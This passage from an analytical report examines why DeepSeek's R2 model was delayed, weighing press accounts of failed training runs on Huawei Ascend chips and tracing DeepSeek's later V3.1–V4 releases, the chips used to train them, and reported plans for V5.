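Coverage also tended to omit that the "main reason" came from a single source. Investing.com's summary attributed the whole account to three people and the main reason to "the report". Tom's Hardware mentioned the single source but weakened the claim, calling the failure "a primary factor".

The source given for the launch forecast also changed. SiliconANGLE attributed the suggestion that R2 might arrive within weeks to Chinese media, but insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) attributed it to the Financial Times. R2 did not appear, but that is little reason to doubt the newspaper's sources if the forecast did not come from them.

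### Smaller models on Huawei chips

On 29 August The Information reported that DeepSeek had not given up on training with Huawei's Ascend chips. Three people with knowledge of the effort said the company had decided to use them to train some of its smaller models and to keep Nvidia's chips for the largest and most powerful. The smaller models would include versions of R2, according to Gülen (2025), *DeepSeek shifts smaller AI to Huawei chips*.

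The plan to train smaller models is what one would expect if the Financial Times was right. A smaller model needs fewer chips, so there are fewer failures and less traffic between them, and a failed run wastes less time and money. Training small models would also let DeepSeek's engineers fix their software before trying a large one again. However, the three people described only a decision, which is not evidence that any version of R2 trained successfully on Ascend.

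### Weighing the explanations

These explanations can all be true. DeepSeek could have lost months on Huawei's chips, started again on Nvidia's, waited for labelled data and ended up with a model that Liang still did not like. The Financial Times reported both his dissatisfaction and the hardware trouble, as TechRadar's summary shows. His dissatisfaction explains why DeepSeek held R2 back, but not why the model was weak. The engineers may have lost too much time, or their ideas may not have worked.

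How much the failed attempt on Ascend delayed R2 depends on when it happened. According to The Information, engineers had spent several months refining R2 by late June, so some version of the model probably existed by the spring. If DeepSeek had trained that version on Nvidia chips, the Ascend attempt may have ended early enough to have delayed R2 by only a few weeks. If the attempt continued into the spring, or if it was the refining that failed on Ascend, the failure could easily explain the missed launch. Dates for the failed runs would help to decide between these possibilities, but none of the sources gave them.

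TrendForce also relayed a report from the Chinese outlet Mydrivers, whose industry sources blamed poor domestic training data and a severe shortage of high-end chips. According to the same report, R1 used OpenAI's existing training data, which is hard to believe as stated, since OpenAI does not share that data. The claim may be a garbled version of OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. It makes the explanation less credible, although a need for better data would fit what the Financial Times' source said about labelling.

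There are good reasons to believe that the attempt to train R2 on Ascend chips happened and went badly. Three people gave the Financial Times the central account, and the problems they described are ones an engineer would predict. The Information reported in August that the largest models were staying on Nvidia chips, which is consistent with that account. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*, the Wall Street Journal later reported that DeepSeek had tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers in 2025, found the results inadequate, and switched to Nvidia chips for some of the training. The Decoder's summary does not name R2, though, and the newspapers may have spoken to some of the same people.

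The main reason for caution is that readers cannot tell who the sources were or what they wanted. In the week of the article, Chinese regulators were asking Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and others to justify their purchases of H20s. A story about Huawei's chips failing would have helped Nvidia and any company that wanted to keep buying from it. There is no evidence that the sources had such a motive, and people with a motive can still tell the truth. But the possibility is a reason to put less trust in the claim that Huawei's chips were the *main* cause, since that was one person's judgement. Someone who knew the hardware side of the project best might also have given the chips the most weight.

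## What did DeepSeek release instead, and on whose chips was it trained?

DeepSeek updated R1 once, in May 2025, and then moved reasoning into its general-purpose V models, which reached V4 in April 2026. It has not said in any release notice that one of these models began as R2. It also has not disclosed which chips it used to pre-train V4, although the training code in its technical report is written largely for Nvidia chips.

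### The releases

The change log that DeepSeek keeps for developers gives these dates for its main models after R1:

| Date | Release | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 | More post-training for R1 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model with a thinking and a non-thinking mode |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Experimental version of V3.2 |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale | Reasoning while using tools; a variant for very long reasoning |
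| 24 April 2026 | V4-Pro and V4-Flash, in preview | New base models, one of them much larger than V3 |
| 31 July and 13 August 2026 | Official V4-Flash and V4-Pro | Better at multi-step tasks |
| 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | New architecture that also accepts images |

R1-0528 came out at the end of May, the month in which Reuters' sources had expected R2. Its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, rose from 70.0 to 87.5, and its score on the coding test LiveCodeBench rose from 63.5 to 73.3. DeepSeek called it a "minor version upgrade" on the model's information page, which SemiAnalysis quotes, and credited the gains to more computing power and better algorithms in post-training. R1-0528 does not appear to have been R2 under another name, although better code was one of the hopes Reuters had reported for R2. According to The Information, DeepSeek's engineers were still refining R2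 in late June.

V3.1 appeared between 15 and 30 August, the window a rumour had given for R2. This is weak evidence that the rumour had a real source, because DeepSeek released or updated models on six dates between R1 and the end of 2025, and a little over a quarter of all 16-day windows in that period included at least one of those dates.

### How reasoning became a mode

In early 2025 developers chose between two DeepSeek models. They used the name "deepseek-chat" for V3, which answered directly, and "deepseek-reasoner" for R1. Raschka explains in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* that the two had the same architecture but differed in their post-training.

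With V3.1, both names led to the same model. DeepSeek told developers in its email *Important Update* (2025) that it had combined the two abilities in V3.1 and would retire the older models. According to DeepSeek's information page for V3.1, changing the chat template switches the model between modes. The template is the standard text that software wraps around a user's message before the model receives it. In post-training, the model learns to work through intermediate steps after one version of the template and to answer at once after the other, using the same parameters in both modes.

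Merging the two models helps a company short of chips. An operator offering both V3 and R1 has to keep two sets of 671 billion parameters in memory, each taking about 670 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. With V3.1 the operator needs only one set, and can move chips between quick questions and hard ones as demand changes. DeepSeek also said V3.1's thinking mode reached answers faster than R1-0528, and eWeek's *DeepSeek V3.1 Outperforms Popular R1 in Benchmarks* gives it 66.0% on a test of fixing real software bugs, against 44.6% for R1-0528.

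By December, DeepSeek (2025) was describing V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale as "reasoning-first models". Speciale is the closest the company has come to releasing a dedicated successor to R1. DeepSeek trained it only on reasoning data, according to the technical report quoted in Willison's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), and reported gold-medal results on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. But DeepSeek treated Speciale as an experiment. The model could not use tools, and DeepSeek planned to close its own service for it after two weeks, though anyone could download the weights.

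*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on V4, describes how DeepSeek now puts reasoning into a general model:

1. It trains a separate specialist for each area, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions. Each specialist starts from the same base model and learns from good examples, then from reinforcement learning with GRPO, the method DeepSeek had used for R1. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question and rewards those that beat the group's average.
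2. It then trains one general model with the specialists as teachers. The general model writes an answer, and training moves the probabilities it gave to each possible next token closer to the specialist's.

A mathematics specialist made this way is roughly what one would expect of a new R model. DeepSeek still builds such models, but uses them as teachers for V4 instead of releasing them as products. With V4 it also dropped the name "deepseek-reasoner", and since August 2026 users have been able to choose among three levels of thinking effort.

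### Was R2 renamed or absorbed?

When V3.1 came out, the R1 label disappeared from DeepSeek's chatbot. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek launches upgraded AI system with stronger agent capability* reported that observers were debating whether the company had postponed R2 or abandoned it. DeepSeek may instead have released R2 under another name.

If DeepSeek renamed R2, the model its engineers were refining in June 2025 later appeared as V3.1, V3.2 or V4. V3.1's release date makes it the best candidate, but on 29 August, eight days after that release, The Information's sources were still describing versions of R2 as models that DeepSeek planned to train. V3.1 was also a modest project, since DeepSeek made its base model by training V3 on another 840 billion tokens, less than 6% of the 14.8 trillion it had used for V3 itself. If R2 was to have a larger base model than V3's, as the forum post claimed,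 it can't have been V3.1, nor can it have been V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters, about as many as V3.

V4 has a larger base, but its design seems to be later. Its attention mechanism builds on the one DeepSeek introduced with V3.2-Exp in September 2025, and it uses a new way of connecting layers that DeepSeek's researchers published around the turn of the year. Companies use their methods before they publish them, so an early version of V4 could have existed in the spring of 2025, but these dates make it unlikely that a model nearly ready for release in May or June was V4.

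The forum's figures do not match V4 either:

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| R2, according to the forum post | 1.2 trillion | 78 billion | 6.5% |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |

V4-Pro has a third more parameters than the rumoured R2 but uses 37% fewer for each token. The forum author's R2 was in effect a larger V3 with roughly the same proportions, whereas DeepSeek made V4-Pro much sparser. V4-Pro is heavily compressed, as the forum author had claimed R2 would be. *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026) gives its download size as 865 gigabytes, or about 4.3 bits per parameter. That is 73% smaller than a 16-bit version, compared with the 83% reduction claimed for R2.

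The weaker claim, that DeepSeek *absorbed* R2, is probably true in some sense. The company kept training reasoning models, and its engineers are unlikely to have thrown away the data, code and lessons from several months of work. But the same would be true of almost any cancelled project, so we learn little from it about what happened to R2.

DeepSeek has not confirmed either version. Its notices for V3.1, V3.2 and V4 do not mention R2. In the V4 notice, DeepSeek (2026) asked readers to rely only on its official accounts for company news, but it did not correct any particular story. The simplest account is that once one model could do both jobs, DeepSeek no longer needed a separate R2, whatever state the project was in. This explains why the name disappeared, but not why R2 missed its original May date, since V3.1 came out three months later.

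### Which chips DeepSeek used for V4

DeepSeek was preparing its models for Chinese chips well before V4. According to eWeek, V3.1 supported a number format called UE8M0 FP8, which suited upcoming Chinese chips. In this format, blocks of 8-bit numbers share a scaling factor that is always a power of two, which hardware can apply with little computation. The Ascend 910C had no built-in support for FP8, so DeepSeek presumably had later chips in mind. V3.1 came out a week after the Financial Times reported the failed training runs, so DeepSeek was still interested in domestic hardware despite the problems with R2.

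Gordon (2026) reported in Fortune's *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* that V4 launched with "full support" from Huawei's chips. This means customers can run the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it is not evidence of how DeepSeek trained it.

The technical report does mention that DeepSeek tested one piece of software on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips. The software divides the model's experts into small groups, so that chips can calculate with one group while tokens travel to the next. Ordinary inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with simpler code. Some other cases ran up to 1.96 times as fast, including reinforcement-learning rollouts, the practice answers that a model writes during post-training.

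Rollouts, the practice answers a model writes during training, are produced by inference. A company could generate them on Ascend chips, update the parameters on Nvidia chips, and truthfully say that it had used Ascend in training. Some press reports said that part of V4's training ran on Ascend, and this is one way they could be right even if no pre-training ran on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek hasn't said whether it split the work this way.

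There is better evidence for training on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek rewrote parts of the backward pass to make training reproducible, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes giving each "SM" its own space in which to add up results. An SM, or streaming multiprocessor, is a unit of an Nvidia chip. DeepSeek also wanted the output of its new code to match, bit for bit, that of code written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. It would have had little reason to do this work for chips it was not using for training. These details do not show which Nvidia chips it used, how many, or whether every stage ran on them.

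DeepSeek wouldn't have needed a new cluster for V4-Pro, either. It trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, and by the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, this comes to:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about three times as much as V3 took. On a cluster like V3's, with 2,048 Nvidia chips running at the same speed, the job would have taken roughly five months. With the tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that press reports said DeepSeek had, it could have been much shorter.

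### Post-training V4 on Ascend

In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a team had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, lists the team's members as Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and two other research institutions in the city. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, says Huawei led the team, while Feng says only that the team included Huawei. DeepSeek is not among the listed members, and the team could post-train the model without it because the weights are public.

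The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute published the technical details, apparently from the same project, in *SLAI T-Rex* (July 2026). With publicly available training code, V4-Pro reached a model FLOPs utilisation of only 11.67% on the 910C. Communication between chips took 52% of the measured running time. The calculations were also inefficient. The slowest, the backward pass of V4's attention mechanism, spent most of its time moving data while the arithmetic units sat idle.

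The engineers raised utilisation to 34.22%, nearly three times as high, by making several changes:

- They split the attention calculation between two chips instead of four, which reduced traffic.
- They moved some of the data needed for updating parameters into ordinary computer memory, because each 910C has only 64 gigabytes of its own.
- They merged long chains of small operations into single ones.
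- They built an AI agent, AuraKernel, that rewrote slow code and tested each new version on the chips.

The result is slightly better than the 30.0% that Huawei's Pangu Team reported for its own mixture-of-experts model, but somewhat below DeepSeek's 38.9% to 43.7% for V3 on Nvidia chips. These comparisons are rough because the models differ.

The starting utilisation of 11.67% may be the most useful number for understanding R2. At that rate, a run planned to take two months at 34% would take almost six. If DeepSeek's first attempts on Ascend in early 2025 were similarly slow, it could have abandoned them even if nothing had crashed. We don't know how slow they were, because R2's design is unknown. They may have been faster, since V4's attention is unusually awkward for Ascend, or slower, since Huawei's software was less mature in 2025.

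The project is much weaker evidence about pre-training. Insiders told the Financial Times that stability was a general weakness of Chinese chips, but the institute's detailed stability test was small. The institute trained V4-Flash, the smaller model, on 128 chips for 800 steps, with no skipped steps or invalid numbers. At 128 examples per step and up to 8,192 tokens per example, that was at most 840 million tokens. DeepSeek had pre-trained the model on 32 trillion, about 38,000 times as many. A cluster of 128 chips also fails far less often than one of several thousand. At the made-up failure rate used earlier, it would run for two weeks between failures.

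So by mid-2026 a capable team could carry out every step of training on a very large DeepSeek model with the 910C, which was already Huawei's best chip in mid-2025. This suggests that R2's trouble came more from software and inexperience than from fundamental limits of the hardware. It doesn't establish whether DeepSeek could have kept thousands of these chips working together for weeks in early 2025.

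### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI models, says it trained its model LongCat-2.0 from scratch, including pre-training, on 50,000 Chinese chips. If so, a Chinese company that isn't a chipmaker has done what DeepSeek reportedly could not do in 2025, and on a far larger cluster than DeepSeek used for V3.

The number of chips doesn't show how well they worked, because a company with enough of them can make up for poor efficiency. At 10% utilisation, 50,000 chips do as much useful work as 12,500 of the same chips at 40%. "Domestic" also covers Chinese makers other than Huawei, so the claim alone isn't evidence about Huawei's Ascend chips. LongCat-2.0 makes a permanent obstacle less likely, but it came after another year of work on Chinese chips and software, so it is compatible with the Financial Times' account of early 2025.

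### The Liang transcript

An unverified transcript attributed to Liang Wenfeng purports to record a meeting with investors on 20 May 2026. In it, Liang says that Huawei had offered DeepSeek about 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, that a frontier training run would need 200,000, and that DeepSeek would not rely on Huawei for its next larger model.

A meeting with investors at that time is plausible, because DeepSeek closed its first funding round the following month. But a forger could have known that the company was raising money.

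The figures are at least consistent with one another. If an Ascend 950 does half as much useful training work as each Nvidia chip DeepSeek used for V3 (a ratio made up for illustration), 16,000 of them would be about four times as powerful as the V3 cluster. They could pre-train another V4-Pro in around six weeks if they ran reliably. A cluster of 200,000 would be nearly fifty times as powerful as V3's, so the "frontier run" in the transcript must be far larger than anything DeepSeek is known to have trained. On these numbers, Huawei's offer of 16,000 chips would have been ample for repeating V4 but only 8% of what the frontier run required.

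If the transcript is genuine, the obstacle had changed since 2025. The Financial Times' sources said DeepSeek had Ascend chips but could not train on them successfully, whereas in the transcript Huawei could not supply enough of them. A shortage of chips in 2026 would not show that the earlier technical problems had been solved.

### Reports about V5

Press reports in autumn 2026 said that Huawei's new training chips were due around the turn of the year. On 30 September, DeepSeek had published versions of much of its basic software for Huawei's Ascend chips, including code for matrix arithmetic and for communication between a model's experts. Shan and Patel (2026) argue in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that Huawei needs a leading lab like DeepSeek to prove its chips, while DeepSeek needs Huawei's chips because it cannot buy enough computing power. They expect DeepSeek to be using mainly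 Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. The software release is firmer evidence of DeepSeek's plans than any leak, since anyone can inspect the code.

On 3 November the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek planned to pre-train its next large model, V5, on Ascend chips. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) specifies the chip and the year. *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) and the news portal Phoenix's *消息称DeepSeek V5计划采用华为昇腾芯片进行预训练* (凤凰网, 2026) both credit STAR Market Daily. The financial portal Eastmoney carried a version from the news agency Cailianshe, *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (东方财富网, 2026), but its opening sentences are almost identical to those in Phoenix's summary. The coverage seems to come from a single report.

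The report's sources were several unnamed people in the supply chain, who may know about orders for chips and servers but are less likely to know which part of a model DeepSeek will train on them. Some may also benefit if investors expect large orders, as suppliers could from the R2 rumours. But the report says DeepSeek had until then used Ascend mainly for inference, which fits the signs that it pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips.

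The V5 plan seems to conflict with the transcript, in which Liang rules out relying on Huawei for the next larger model. Huawei may have offered more chips between May and November, the transcript may be false, or the two accounts may concern different models. In September DeepSeek described V4.1-Flash as the smallest member of a new family, so a larger V4.1 could come before V5. DeepSeek has not announced V5. The latest entry in its change log, from 13 November 2026, covers web search and other developer tools.
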